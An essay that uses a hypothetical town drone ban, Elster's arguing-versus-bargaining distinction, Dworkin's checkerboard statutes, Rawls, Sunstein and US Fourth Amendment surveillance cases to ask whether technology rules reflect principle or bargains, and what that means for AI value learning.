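# Principle or bargain? What the history of technology rules can teach a system that learns values

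## What separates a reasoned extension of a value from a bargain?

Governments, courts and churches have made rules for new technologies from the printing press to in vitro fertilisation. Rule-makers usually say they are applying a value their society already holds, such as safety or respect for human life, to a case nobody had foreseen. But there are often other possible explanations. An industry may have wanted to keep out a competitor, a church may have had votes to deliver, or an old decision may have become too expensive to undo. Historians and lawyers have long argued over which explanation fits which rule. The argument now matters to artificial intelligence researchers too, because some of them hope a machine could learn what people value by studying laws and rulings.

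Even a small case shows the difficulty. Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels by drone in a town, and the town council bans the drones. Nobody in the town disputes the safety principle that nothing heavy may hang over a public street unless someone has fastened it, which is why shop signs need bolts. A loaded drone is heavy and only its motors hold it up, so the principle supports the ban. The town's couriers also support the ban, since the drones would take their work. The largest church teaches that work should stop on the day of rest, and the company refuses to ground its fleet on Sundays. An earlier council also passed a by-law in 1911 that forbids flying anything above the rooftops, because balloons were frightening the horses. The horses are gone, but insurers and the fire brigade have planned around the by-law ever since.

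Any of these would have been enough to produce the ban, and each illustrates a general source of rules. *Principled extrapolation* means deciding a new case by working out what a value accepted in older cases requires, as when the council reasons from shop signs to drones. *Bargaining* means reaching a decision through threats, promises and trades whose force depends on what each party can give or withhold. The couriers, for example, might threaten to stop the evening run to the pharmacy. *Religious politics* is the influence of churches, religious parties and clerical authority on a rule, whether by argument (a sermon that persuades councillors) or by power (a bloc of votes at the next election). *Path dependence* is the tendency of an early decision to persist because reversing it gets harder over time. The council will probably cite safety in the preamble whatever its motive, so it helps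 to distinguish the *outcome*, the rule the council adopts, from the *stated reasons*, the justification it publishes.

On the drones, all four sources agree. They stop agreeing when the next machine arrives:

| Next machine | Safety principle | Couriers' interest | Church's teaching | 1911 by-law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement robot that delivers parcels every day | allow | ban | ban | allow |
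| Advertising balloon, tied to the town hall on weekdays | allow | allow | allow | ban |
| Window-cleaning robot that climbs house fronts without a rope, weekdays only | ban | allow | allow | allow |
| Automatic car wash, open on Sundays | allow | allow | ban | allow |

Someone who thinks the town banned drones for safety would allow the pavement robot and stop the window cleaner, while someone who thinks the ban was a win for the couriers would expect the reverse.

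### Arguing and bargaining

Much of the vocabulary for telling a reasoned extension of a value from a bargain comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, who divides the ways groups reach decisions into arguing and bargaining. Gambetta (1998), in *Claro!*, describes bargaining as an exchange of threats and promises, and arguing as an attempt to persuade others on matters of principle or fact. Eriksen (2009), in *Explicating Social Action*, explains that people who argue make assertions they claim to be valid, and the validity of an assertion does not depend on who makes it. In bargaining, by contrast, the result depends on whether people believe each other's threats and promises, which in turn depends on the resources each side can use outside the negotiation.

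*Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster, 1995) lists some of these resources in assemblies that write constitutions: foreign powers, police and armies, terrorism, control over crowds, electoral prospects, and the time to hold out longer than the other side. Vote trading is a milder form of bargaining, in which the threat is to withhold a vote on something the other party badly wants.

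The Federal Convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787 provides examples of both bargaining and reasoning from a value. Gunning Bedford, a delegate who wanted the small states to keep an equal vote, told the large states that if they dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. He added that he did not mean to intimidate anybody. He phrased his remark as a prediction, but it could sway the large states only as far as they believed the small states would do it. George Mason argued that future Western states should enter the union as equals. He said the delegates should not sacrifice what they knew to be right merely because it might favour states that did not yet exist. Those states had no delegates at the convention and could threaten nobody, so any effect his speech had must have come from something other than a threat.

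Elster keeps these two procedures apart from the motives people bring to them, which he sorts into interest, passion and reason, where reason means an impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights. The separation is easy to lose. The couriers want the drone ban out of interest, but they may get it by making a perfectly good argument about falling parcels, and Elster observes that groups with something to gain usually do argue in public as if they had nothing to gain. Refusing to bargain does not settle the motive either. In August 1789 three leaders of the French assembly offered Jean-Joseph Mounier, who was working on the new constitution, an absolute veto for the king and a second chamber if he would give way on other points. Mounier refused, and said afterwards that he did not think it right to make concessions on a matter of principle. Later historians concluded that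 he was so sure of winning that he saw no need to concede anything. (He lost.)

### Checkerboards

Some bargains are visible in the text of the rule. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin built part of his theory of law on this observation in *Law's Empire* (1986). His central idea, *integrity*, is that a community's law should form one coherent set of principles. Legislators owe their citizens statutes that are consistent with one another, and judges should interpret existing law as expressing such a set. The clearest violation of integrity is what Dworkin called a *checkerboard* statute, in which lawmakers who disagree about a question of principle give each side some of the cases and draw the line between them arbitrarily. *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally* (Besson, 2003) gives the example of a law that compromises over the right to life by allowing abortion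 only for women with blue eyes.

In the town, a checkerboard rule would let drones fly only over streets with an odd number of letters in their names. Nobody would mind such a split in deciding which day to collect rubbish. But if the reason for the ban is that a parcel might fall on someone, people in the odd streets face the same danger as everyone else.

Checkerboard statutes are philosophically interesting because people dislike them even though they ought to be popular. Each side gets part of what it wants, each has had its fair share of power, and a person who thinks that drones are dangerous should prefer half a ban to none. Yet Dworkin wrote, in a passage that Besson quotes, "We would prefer either of the alternative solutions to the checkerboard compromise." He took this as evidence that people care about integrity as a value in its own right, separate from justice and fair procedure.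 Robert Westmoreland rejects the claim that only integrity condemns such statutes. If he is right, the distaste for checkerboards is still real and still useful for spotting a bargain, but it is weaker evidence that people value integrity for its own sake than Dworkin thought.

Not every rule with exceptions is a checkerboard, and Besson develops a distinction of Dworkin's that explains why. In an *external* compromise, people decide which scheme of principles to adopt, and any exception rests on an independent principle. In an *internal* compromise, the exception has no such basis. An inheritance tax at a rate well short of confiscation can be an external compromise, since it gives weight to both the freedom to dispose of one's property and equality of resources. The town could likewise allow drones over the river and the fields, where nobody walks, or let them carry urgent medicine anywhere.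 In both cases, a person who accepted the safety principle could see the reason for the exception.

The test has two weaknesses. First, it depends on what one counts as a principle. Besson's example of an internal compromise is a tax cut that limits equality for the sake of efficiency and economic incentives. She classes it as internal because people do not usually regard efficiency and incentives as independent principles, but many economists would disagree. Second, and more seriously, although an arbitrary line is good evidence of a bargain, a clean line is poor evidence of principle, because a party strong enough to win outright doesn't need to compromise. A total victory for the couriers would produce a rule coherent enough to satisfy Dworkin. Besson makes a related point about democracy, which she thinks is better understood as a procedure for choosing one of the contending views than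 as a way of blending them. A vote between irreconcilable camps can therefore produce a rule that looks coherent.

### Treaties, consensus and agreement without reasons

If the text of a rule can mislead, one might look at why people follow it. Rawls (1987) asks in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* what keeps a society together when its members disagree about religion and morality, and contrasts two answers. A *modus vivendi* is like a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each keeps to the terms because breaking them would be against its interests, and each is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. In an *overlapping consensus*, people with different doctrines affirm the same political principles, each on their own moral grounds. Rawls's model case includes believers whose faith itself leads them to toleration, followers of a liberal philosophy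 like Kant's or Mill's, and people who find the political principles sufficient without any deeper theory.

Rawls's test for telling the two apart is whether each party would keep supporting the arrangement if that party became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed it. Both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so any toleration between them would have lasted only until one side was strong enough to end it. Applying the test to the town means asking whether the couriers would still support the ban if they sold their vans and bought shares in the drone company.

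A rule that outlasts a change of power may still rest on a bargain. The political scientist Jacqueline Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, accepts Rawls's definitions but uses formal models of self-enforcing democracy to argue that citizens who calculate only their own advantage can sustain a democratic order through large shifts of power. Her argument concerns whole constitutions, and a single ban may well be more fragile. Basu also points out that in Rawls's own account an overlapping consensus develops out of a modus vivendi. People may first accept a rule as a truce and later come to believe in it, so the answer to "principle or bargain?" can change over time.

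Rawls's parties agree on principles, but the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that agreement in law is usually more specific. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) calls an agreement *incompletely theorized* when people agree on something without agreeing on the theory behind it. People may share a general principle but disagree about what it entails, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. They may share a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination by government, while disagreeing about both its foundations and affirmative action. Sunstein is most interested in cases where people agree on a particular result and a modest, low-level explanation of it, but would never agree on the deeper reason. For example, some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans have obligations to nature, others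 because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant may yield a medicine.

This differs from a compromise, and the difference matters when interpreting outcomes. In the standard compromise, as Besson describes it, parties who cannot agree on A or B accept C, which is neither side's choice. Under Sunstein's agreements, everybody may get the result they would have chosen anyway. The drone ban could be one of these agreements, if the safety-minded, the couriers, the churchgoers and the friends of the old by-law all voted for it with a clear conscience and without a deal.

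Sunstein considers such agreements a virtue, especially for judges, who must decide many cases quickly and have no business attacking their colleagues' deepest commitments. But he notes that legislators have often managed to create regulatory agencies only by agreeing on phrases such as "reasonable" or "a margin of safety", and that people who were not parties to the agreement must then work out what these phrases mean. An official who asks what the drone ban implies for the pavement robot is in the same position, because the council agreed on the ban but not on any column of the table.

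### When the sources overlap

Several of these sources are often at work at once, and an interested party can be right. The couriers' motive doesn't affect whether parcels fall, and without their lobbying the council might never have looked into the matter. Eriksen makes a similar point against Elster about the history of the vote. Elster held that people who wanted to limit the vote to the literate were really acting from prejudice or group interest. Eriksen replies that many of them probably believed what they said, namely that reading and property went with knowledge and independent judgment, and that only more evidence could show otherwise. He thinks Elster's theory of action leads Elster to favour self-interest as an explanation before he has seen enough evidence. This seems a fair complaint, although Eriksen can't directly observe the motives of nineteenth-century property owners either.

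Religious influence can also work through either argument or power. The believers Rawls describes reach toleration by reasoning from their own doctrine. In the town, a theologian who asks whether an unattended drone does "work" on the day of rest, and looks for guidance in how the church once treated windmills and slow ovens, is doing principled extrapolation in the strictest sense. But only part of the town accepts the value she is extending. If the council adopts her conclusion because churchgoers could decide the next election, the rule may still be a product of power, even if her reasoning is flawless.

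Precedent is the subtlest case, because a council can keep an old rule out of inertia or by considered choice. Dworkin compared the judge to an author who must add a chapter to a novel that others have begun. Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) quotes Sunstein's account of the image, in which the new author has to interpret the earlier chapters and cannot disregard them. On this view, a council acts for a reason if it extends the 1911 by-law to drones because the town should treat things falling from the sky alike. Sunstein also quotes Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, giving a humbler reason for following precedent. The commission that wrote federal sentencing guidelines built on past practice instead of ranking crimes by a theory of what they deserve, because there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions". To tell whether a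 council keeps the by-law only because of path dependence, one would have to ask whether it would still do so if repealing it took no money or effort.

This matters for *value learning*, the attempt to have a system infer what people value from data about their choices, judgments or institutions. Such a system would be given the drone ban, and perhaps its preamble, and would then have to work out what they imply for the pavement robot. A thousand more bans on which safety, trade, church and by-law all agree would not show which of them to follow, a problem that can be stated exactly in formal terms. A case where the sources of a decision disagree would help. Elster describes one from Czechoslovakia after the fall of communism, where Václav Havel and his advisers wrote the electoral law for the first free parliament. Majority voting would have let their own movement sweep the elections, and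 Havel also liked it because people could vote for individuals. But they chose proportional representation because they wanted every political tendency in the chamber, including the Communists. An observer can learn a good deal about their values from that decision, and much less from a party that picks the rule under which it wins. Even a perfect record might not be enough, though. If the ban was an incompletely theorized agreement, no single value lies behind it, and if it was a bargain, a system that treats it as a statement of values will partly learn who had bargaining power, such as who could stop delivering to the pharmacy without much loss.

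## Can the written record show which one produced a rule?

Suppose a historian finds the minutes of the meeting at which the town council banned the drones. Nineteen councillors spoke, all of them mentioned falling parcels, and nobody mentioned the couriers. The historian learns little from this about the councillors' motives. A councillor who cared only about safety would have talked about safety, but so would one who had promised the couriers a vote, because admitting the promise would win over nobody who hadn't made the same one. A speech is evidence for one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. If a sincere councillor would talk about safety 99 times in 100, and one who had promised the couriers a vote would do so 95 times, hearing the speech raises the odds that the councillor is sincere by about four per cent.

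### Why interested people argue

In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French version of a 1995 chapter, Elster asks why anyone who only wants to get their way would bother with arguments. He assumes that everyone in an assembly is rational and self-interested. He thinks this is unrealistic, but it makes the puzzle clearer.

He finds several answers. A speaker who seems to stand on principle also seems ready to take a loss rather than compromise, so others may give way first, which suits people with little else to bargain with. Interested speakers need the votes of people who have no stake, and those people may respond to an impartial argument even when they know the speaker's motive. A fair-sounding reason lets a beaten minority give in without humiliation. Many assemblies have a norm against openly pleading one's own interest, and speakers who break it can suffer for it.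 Finally, the legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued that legislators present a favour to a small group as serving the public interest because this makes it harder for the public and rival groups to find out what the law really does.

All of these answers hold only if some people sincerely care about impartial reasons. A council has no reason to disguise a private deal if the public doesn't mind private deals. So a preamble about safety is weak evidence of why the council acted, but fairly good evidence of which reasons the townspeople will accept.

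Elster also holds that the pretence changes what people do. *Alchemies of the Mind* (Elster 1997) describes two limits on it. The *consistency constraint* arises because people are worse off if they are caught giving incompatible justifications. A courier who has spoken movingly about falling parcels can't easily object next month when the council wants straps on the couriers' own roof racks. The *imperfection constraint* arises because people are also worse off if their justification is too obviously self-serving. If rich people argue that a tax cut for all the rich, and only the rich, will eventually benefit everyone, few will believe them. They would do better to argue for a cut that leaves out some of the rich and includes some people who are less wealthy.

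The resulting rule serves the interest only imperfectly. In the 1920s Yale wanted fewer Jewish students, but a recent scandal at Harvard had made open quotas risky. Yale adopted geographical diversity instead, knowing that most of its Jewish applicants came from the north-east. The policy could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee and harm a Protestant from Hoboken, which made it hard to attack as discrimination. Similarly, people who could read were more likely to own property, but not all of them did, so a literacy test for voters looked less suspicious than a property test. At various times Americans also used literacy tests to keep Black people and Catholics out of politics.

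Elster calls the effect of these constraints the civilising force of hypocrisy. Because powerful people must look for an impartial argument near their interest, they ask for less than they could have extracted by threats, and on average the outcome is fairer. He admits this is speculative, and in 1997 he was still only proposing an experiment to test whether people prefer a principle that fits their interest moderately to one that fits it perfectly. His own Yale example suggests the force can be quite weak. The Jewish applicant from Milwaukee gained something, but the policy still had most of a quota's effect on applicants from New York.

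Hypocrisy also depends on an audience, so it matters where a record was made. The Federal Convention of 1787 met behind closed doors, and delegates from the slave states barely tried to defend slavery on moral grounds. They threatened to leave the union and pointed out that their states might not ratify a constitution that went against them. Elster suspects they would have had to be more delicate in public. A historian with only the published speeches of a public assembly might never see this kind of bargain.

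Even in a complete transcript, a threat can be disguised as a statement of fact. Elster gives the example of a union leader who tells an employer that he won't be able to keep his members from striking if the offer doesn't improve. Formally this is a prediction, and the employer can't be sure it is anything else. Bedford's remark about foreign allies in 1787 was similar. A few days later, Gouverneur Morris replied that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would, and the gallows would finish its work. Another delegate quickly explained that Morris had only been describing the likely consequences of anarchy. Bedford now said he had never meant that the small states would invite foreigners in, only that foreigners might see an advantage in helping them.

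### Counting arguments

Some political scientists have nevertheless tried to measure arguing and bargaining in real negotiations. Katharina Holzinger, who rejects the idea that the two are opposites, used speech-act theory, which classifies utterances by what the speaker does in making them. For example, "Parcels fall" is an assertion, while "ground the fleet on Sundays and you will have our votes" is a promise. A researcher can sort and count the utterances in a transcript this way. Holzinger applied the method to a mediation over a waste-management plan in Germany and found that the parties both argued and bargained, often pressing their demands by giving reasons.

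She then compared the mediation with a German parliamentary debate on embryonic stem cells. *Context or Conflict Types* (Holzinger, 2005) reports that the type of conflict has an important effect on whether people argue or bargain, and that the institution in which they meet also matters. Such debates may therefore mislead anyone who reads them as evidence of motive. Members of parliament may argue a lot about embryos partly because the topic and the setting encourage arguing.

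A more basic problem with counting is that justifications almost always outnumber threats and promises in negotiations, as the German political scientist Thomas Risse observes in *Reden ist (immer noch) nicht billig* ("Talk is (still) not cheap"). A count will therefore nearly always make reason look dominant, even though one well-placed threat can have more effect than a hundred clever arguments. A single argument can also have a large effect in talks that are mostly bargaining. Risse thinks that in such talks in June 1990, an argument persuaded Mikhail Gorbachev to agree that a united Germany could belong to NATO.

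Risse had reached this view partly through a project he directed with Harald Müller in the early 2000s. They chose to study multilateral negotiations because diplomats arrive with instructions to advance their country's interests, so if arguments matter there, they probably matter more widely. *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations* (Ulbert, Risse and Müller 2004) reports that the researchers first wanted to see whether arguing or bargaining dominated each phase. They found arguing in every phase, almost always mixed with bargaining, and they couldn't be sure whether a given negotiator was looking for the truth or for an advantage. Nicole Deitelhoff and Müller discussed these difficulties in *Theoretical Paradise: Empirically Lost?* (2005) and concluded that researchers could not tell the two modes apart by looking for the speakers' underlying orientation.

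The project therefore changed its question from whether negotiators argue to the more useful one of when arguments change the result. Ulbert and colleagues looked for changes that other explanations could not account for, such as an item reaching the agenda against the wishes of powerful states, or a state ending up with a different position from the one it started with. In several cases they saw stronger parties move towards arguments made by weaker ones. They think that, to have influence, even a purely strategic negotiator must seem open to reasons, and may then find it hard to back out, which Risse calls "argumentative entrapment". This is close to Elster's consistency constraint, and the project adds some evidence for it from diplomacy.

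One of their signs is more doubtful. They propose that when the parties to an agreement give identical reasons for it, they probably reached a reasoned consensus, and when they give different reasons, a compromise. But people can agree on a rule for different reasons without compromising, as in what Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements. Identical reasons are also ambiguous, because allies who have made a deal usually agree on what to tell the press.

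Another approach is to ask the negotiators. Naurin (2007) surveyed representatives of all the EU member states in the working groups of the Council, where national officials prepare decisions. He wanted to distinguish people who give reasons to find the best answer from people who give reasons as part of a friendly bargain. Transcripts hardly ever show this difference, and he argued that the only way to identify it is to study why people give reasons. Arguing was common, though its frequency varied considerably between groups. It was most common in intergovernmental policy areas and among the most powerful and best-connected participants. Naurin concludes that people argue when they feel confident and in control, and bargain when they have more to lose.

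Elster had suggested that the strong bargain while the weak appeal to principle. He and Naurin may be describing different things, since Elster had in mind people who use principles for effect, and Naurin was trying to identify people who mean them. But Naurin relied on officials' reports of their own motives, and a confident official from a large state may simply have a more flattering view of the negotiations.

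We have better evidence about when arguments work. *Constitutional Talk* compares how conferences of EU governments and the European Convention, which discussed a constitution for the Union, handled the simplification of the EU's legal instruments and the question of a single legal personality. Arguing was especially effective in the Convention, which the paper attributes to open debate combined with uncertainty about how members were supposed to behave. This fits Elster's view that publicity encourages arguing, but it fits less well with his fear that people who have taken a position in public will be too proud to change their minds.

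### What judges wrote

An experimenter, unlike a historian, can change the cause and see whether the stated reasons change with it. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) did this with roughly thirty US federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. Each judge had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal, using briefs that concentrated on a single point of law. The experimenters independently varied which side a fairly weak precedent favoured and, through legally irrelevant details, how sympathetic the defendant was.

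Spamann and Klöhn surveyed law professors, who expected the precedent to affect the judges' decisions more than the defendant's personal characteristics would. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics.

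The experiment was small, and the judges were deciding a made-up appeal in an unfamiliar body of law with a weak precedent, so it doesn't show that precedent generally has no influence on American judges. But it is unusually direct evidence, because the experimenters knew what had influenced the decisions, while someone who had only the written opinions would have attributed the decisions to precedent and policy. The judges needn't have been dishonest, since each saw only one defendant and a person can easily be swayed by something without noticing it.

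### Five tests

Outside the laboratory, five kinds of evidence depend less on what people said. None is decisive, but they fail for different reasons, so two that agree are stronger evidence than one alone.

The historian can start by checking whether the council treats like cases alike, since that is what having a principle means. A principle and an interest will usually favor different decisions in some case, so if a council allows the window-cleaning robot but bans the pavement robot, those decisions are better evidence of which one produced the rules than all nineteen speeches.

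It is hard to decide which cases are alike. At the Federal Convention, those who wanted Senate seats in proportion to population appealed to equal treatment of people, while those who wanted an equal number for each state appealed to equal treatment of states. In the French assembly of 1789, opponents of citizenship for Jews argued that Jews did not do military service, a general criterion that anyone might fail, rather than objecting to Jews as such. A motivated person can nearly always find a distinction like this. Writing about wage negotiations, Elster estimated that a group could use well over a hundred plausible-sounding norms to support its claim.

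A council can also treat similar cases alike without acting on principle, since under Elster's consistency constraint a hypocrite does so for fear of exposure. Inconsistency can be innocent too, because councils change members between one machine and the next and don't always read their predecessors' minutes. On the whole, though, an unexplained difference between two similar cases is stronger evidence of a bargain than a match is of principle.

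It also helps to ask who supported the rule against their own interests. If a councillor had put her savings into the drone company and still voted for the ban, her vote would be hard to explain by self-interest. Members of the French assembly also voted against their own interests when Robespierre persuaded them to bar themselves from the first ordinary legislature. Elster thinks this addressed a real problem, because the deputies would otherwise have been designing an institution in which they expected to sit.

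Yet the historian François Furet saw the same vote as a disastrous case of populist one-upmanship. If he was right, the deputies gained a reputation for virtue. Fear can produce the same pattern. In September 1789 the assembly rejected a second chamber and gave the king only a suspensive veto. Elster attributes much of this to deputies who feared for their lives, as lists of those who opposed radical measures were going round Paris. Losers may also have received compensation that the vote doesn't show, such as support on another bill. And because of the imperfection constraint, a clever party will accept a small loss to make its argument more believable. The test works best when the loss is large and the voter is safe and uncompensated.

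Comparing towns can help when one town's record is inconclusive. If towns with strong courier firms ban drones and equally crowded towns without them do not, this suggests that the couriers influenced the rule. Historians of the American constitution have long done something similar by comparing delegates' votes with the property and debts of the delegates and their constituents. R. A. McGuire found in 1988 that the constituents' economic interests explained the votes better than the delegates' own, though both mattered.

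However, Elster points out that the states had to ratify the constitution, so a delegate with no thought for anyone's interest might still have voted as his constituents wished to get it ratified. A vote that matches an interest therefore does not prove that the voter shared it. Comparisons between towns can also suffer from a *confound*, a second cause that moves together with the one under study. Towns with many couriers are probably dense, so a falling parcel is more likely to hit someone there. Agreement between places can mislead too, because councils may copy each other. If nine of ten councils copied the first one's drone ban, the ten bans are not ten separate judgments that drones are dangerous.

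We can also compare a rule at different times. If the courier firms close and the ban stays, something other than their interest must now be supporting it. This is close to Rawls's test of a change in power.

A rule can survive for reasons other than principle. Path dependence keeps the 1911 by-law in force. Politicians who publicly defended a rule on principle may also be unable to retreat without embarrassment. In other cases, people come to believe their own arguments. *Alchemies of the Mind* cites research on wage negotiations which raises the possibility that negotiators choose flattering comparisons for strategic reasons, then forget they did so and come to see them as fair. A drone ban that began as a favour to the couriers might similarly become a sincere safety rule within a few years. A rule's survival is therefore evidence of what supports it today, but only weak evidence of where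 it came from. Early repeal is equally ambiguous, since the drones may just have become safer.

Lastly, the exemptions and dates in the rule itself can be evidence. The ban might spare any aircraft registered before 1 March, and the mayor's cousin might be the only person who owned one by then. As with Besson's internal compromises, the historian looks for an independent principle behind the exception and, if there is none, asks whose vote it won. Elster mentions a real example, which the economist Edward Zajac called striking: attempts to "vintage" utility rates, so that old customers pay less than new ones for the same service.

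But people often feel that old customers have a claim. They may have bought a house or installed a boiler because of the old price, and protecting people who relied on existing rules is a respectable principle. A cut-off may also be arbitrary without coming from a bargain. If drones above two kilograms are dangerous, those of 1.9 kilograms are nearly as dangerous, but the council has to put the line somewhere, and a clear line that is slightly wrong may serve safety better than a vague one. The exact number is then arbitrary, but the principle of safety still explains why there is a limit.

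A skilful drafter can also supply a principle for an exemption afterwards, as Yale did with geography, so it may help to find out which came first. Elster mentions American state colleges that gave applicants points for disadvantages and sometimes set the weights to admit a predetermined number of minority students. The published formula looked the same either way, so telling the difference would require earlier drafts or the memory of someone who was present when the college chose the weights.

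## Did courts follow a principle when they applied old law to new devices?

Courts leave a better record than town councils. Judges publish their reasons, dissenting judges usually publish theirs, and many of the same judges may decide similar cases over many years. The US Supreme Court's rulings on police surveillance are probably the best place to look for rule-makers extending an accepted value to new machines.

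The value comes from the US Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. The framers were thinking of officers who broke down doors and went through desks. Police have since acquired devices that let them learn from the street what goes on in a house, and for each one the Supreme Court has had to decide whether using it counts as a "search". If it does, the police generally need a warrant, which a magistrate should issue only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. If it doesn't, the amendment lets them use the device on anybody.

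### Four devices

Roy Olmstead smuggled whiskey from Canada to Seattle during Prohibition and ran the business by telephone. Federal agents tapped his lines from poles in public streets. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Court held by five votes to four that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that the agents had entered no building and taken no object, and that the wires were no more part of Olmstead's house than the highways they ran along. In the best-known dissent, Louis Brandeis argued that in 1791 the government could get at private papers only by breaking in. Science had since provided subtler means, so he thought the amendment had to cover unjustified intrusions on privacy by any method. The Court had protected sealed letters in the post since the 1870s, and Brandeis saw no difference between a sealed letter and a private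 call. Taft answered that the amendment mentions papers, which include letters but not conversations.

The Court abandoned *Olmstead* in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Charles Katz had phoned in illegal bets from a public booth, and agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of it. The Court held by seven votes to one that this was a search. Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that someone who shuts the door of a booth and pays for a call may assume that the words will not be broadcast to the world. John Harlan, who agreed, proposed the test that judges still use: a search occurs when the government violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Hugo Black dissented. He thought that nobody can search or seize a conversation, that the framers knew about eavesdropping and had not banned it, and that judges should not update the text.

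In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), agents pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house from the street, found that part of the garage was unusually hot, and concluded that he was growing marijuana under lamps. Antonin Scalia wrote for a majority of five that the agents had searched the house. By using technology the general public didn't have, they had learned something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by going in. John Paul Stevens wrote for the four dissenters that the imager had measured only the outside of the walls. He accepted that future devices might be a threat, but thought the Court should rule on those when they arrived.

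*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned the records that phone companies keep of which cell sites a phone connects to. Investigators obtained Timothy Carpenter's records without a warrant and used them to place him near a string of robberies when they happened. The Court held, five to four, that getting a week or more of such records is a search. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that police had never been able to afford to follow somebody everywhere for long, and that phone records let them track anyone cheaply, including their past movements. In the main dissent, Anthony Kennedy wrote that the records belonged to the phone company and that older rulings on business records had already settled the matter.

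Read in order, these rulings are strong evidence that courts followed a principle when they extended old law to new devices. A gambler, a marijuana grower and an armed robber all won against the federal government, though none of them had political influence. Sympathy, which moved the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, can hardly explain the results either.

### Translation and equilibrium

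The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calls Brandeis's approach *translation*. In *Fidelity in Translation* (1993), he argued that the meaning of a legal text depends on the setting in which it was written as well as on its words. If a judge keeps applying the words in the same way after the setting changes, their meaning may change. The judge should therefore work out what the rule did in its original setting and look for the reading that does the same thing now. For example, a rule against breaking into houses once kept most private talk private, because an officer had to get close to hear it. After the telephone, the same rule protected much less. Translators are not supposed to improve the original, so on this theory a judge may change how the rule applies but not the value behind it.

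Orin Kerr, a law professor, makes a narrower claim that is easier to check. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), he argues that the Supreme Court tries to keep police power roughly constant. The Court tightens the rule when a new tool or practice makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and loosens it when one makes evidence much harder to get. The baseline is "Year Zero", an imaginary time when neither police nor criminals had any tools.

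The cases in which courts loosened limits on police searches matter because judges who merely favored privacy would not have decided them that way. Before cars, smugglers had to move their goods slowly and more or less in the open. In the 1920s, a bootlegger could lock whiskey in the trunk and drive off as fast as a train. The Court responded by letting police search cars without a warrant if they had probable cause, a rule that still stands. It justifies the rule by saying that drivers expect less privacy and that a car may be gone before a warrant arrives. Kerr finds the first reason circular, since drivers expect less privacy partly because police may search their cars, and he doesn't think the second requires a special rule for cars. He believes the judges were instead reacting to a shift in power from police to criminals. Judges often did not write down the principle Kerr describes.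 He says they usually made these adjustments by intuition, and he supports this claim partly with lower-court decisions, briefs and private letters.

*Kyllo* fits the theory best, because Scalia said outright that his rule preserved the degree of privacy that existed when the amendment was adopted. *Katz*, *Carpenter* and two rulings on radio beepers also fit. In 1983 the Court allowed police to follow a car on public roads with a hidden beeper, as they could have done by driving behind it. A year later it required a warrant for monitoring a beeper inside a house, where an officer would have needed one to go in and look. In Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr calls equilibrium adjustment "now the Supreme Court's adopted methodology", citing *Carpenter* and *Riley v. California*. In *Riley*, the Court ruled unanimously in 2014 that police need a warrant to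 search the phone of someone they arrest, although they need none to search that person's handbag.

*Olmstead* doesn't fit Kerr's theory, because the Court for 39 years let the police keep the advantage that wiretapping gave them. Kerr points out that in 1920 only about a third of American homes had a telephone, and most of those shared a line with other families, so the telephone had not yet replaced private meetings. He also argues that courts do better to wait until a technology has stabilized. That may be good advice, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a failure to adjust can always count as waiting. Kerr himself concedes some exceptions. Remedies for illegal searches have expanded and contracted without restoring any balance, and in the "special needs" and administrative cases, mostly from the 1980s, the Court just weighed costs and benefits.

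Other cases fit only if one describes them the right way. In a 1986 case, a man grew marijuana behind a ten-foot fence, and police who couldn't see past it looked down on the plants from an aircraft at about 1,000 feet. The Court allowed this because they had seen the plants from public airspace. Kerr treats the fence as a countermeasure that the police were entitled to defeat. But a constable in 1791 couldn't have seen over a ten-foot fence from the ground either, so one could as easily call the aircraft a new government tool and expect the Court to tighten the rule. Kerr also explains the government's wide power to demand business records as an adjustment to white-collar crime, which investigators often can't prove without documents. But the 1906 case in which the Court loosened the rule on such demands arose under a new antitrust law. The government had no earlier level of power to enforce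 that law, so the Court seems to have been making sure a new policy would work more than restoring a balance.

Scalia's rule in *Kyllo* has a similar problem, because it applies only to technology that is not in general public use. If thermal cameras become common, the police may be able to point them at houses without a warrant, and the rule would no longer preserve the privacy people had in 1791.

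Kerr observes that the majority and the dissenters in *Kyllo* shared the same approach and disagreed only about whether the imager was already a serious enough change. This is good evidence that all nine justices accepted the value, but it also means the value did not decide the case. Kerr quotes a stronger criticism from a textbook author, who wrote that the Court is "looking in a mirror" when it consults society's judgment. Blackman (2011), in *Scott Greenfield reviews Orin Kerr's new article*, reports the complaint by Greenfield, a defence lawyer, that the balance is only what five justices see, and that the theory weighs the police against criminals although the amendment protects everyone.

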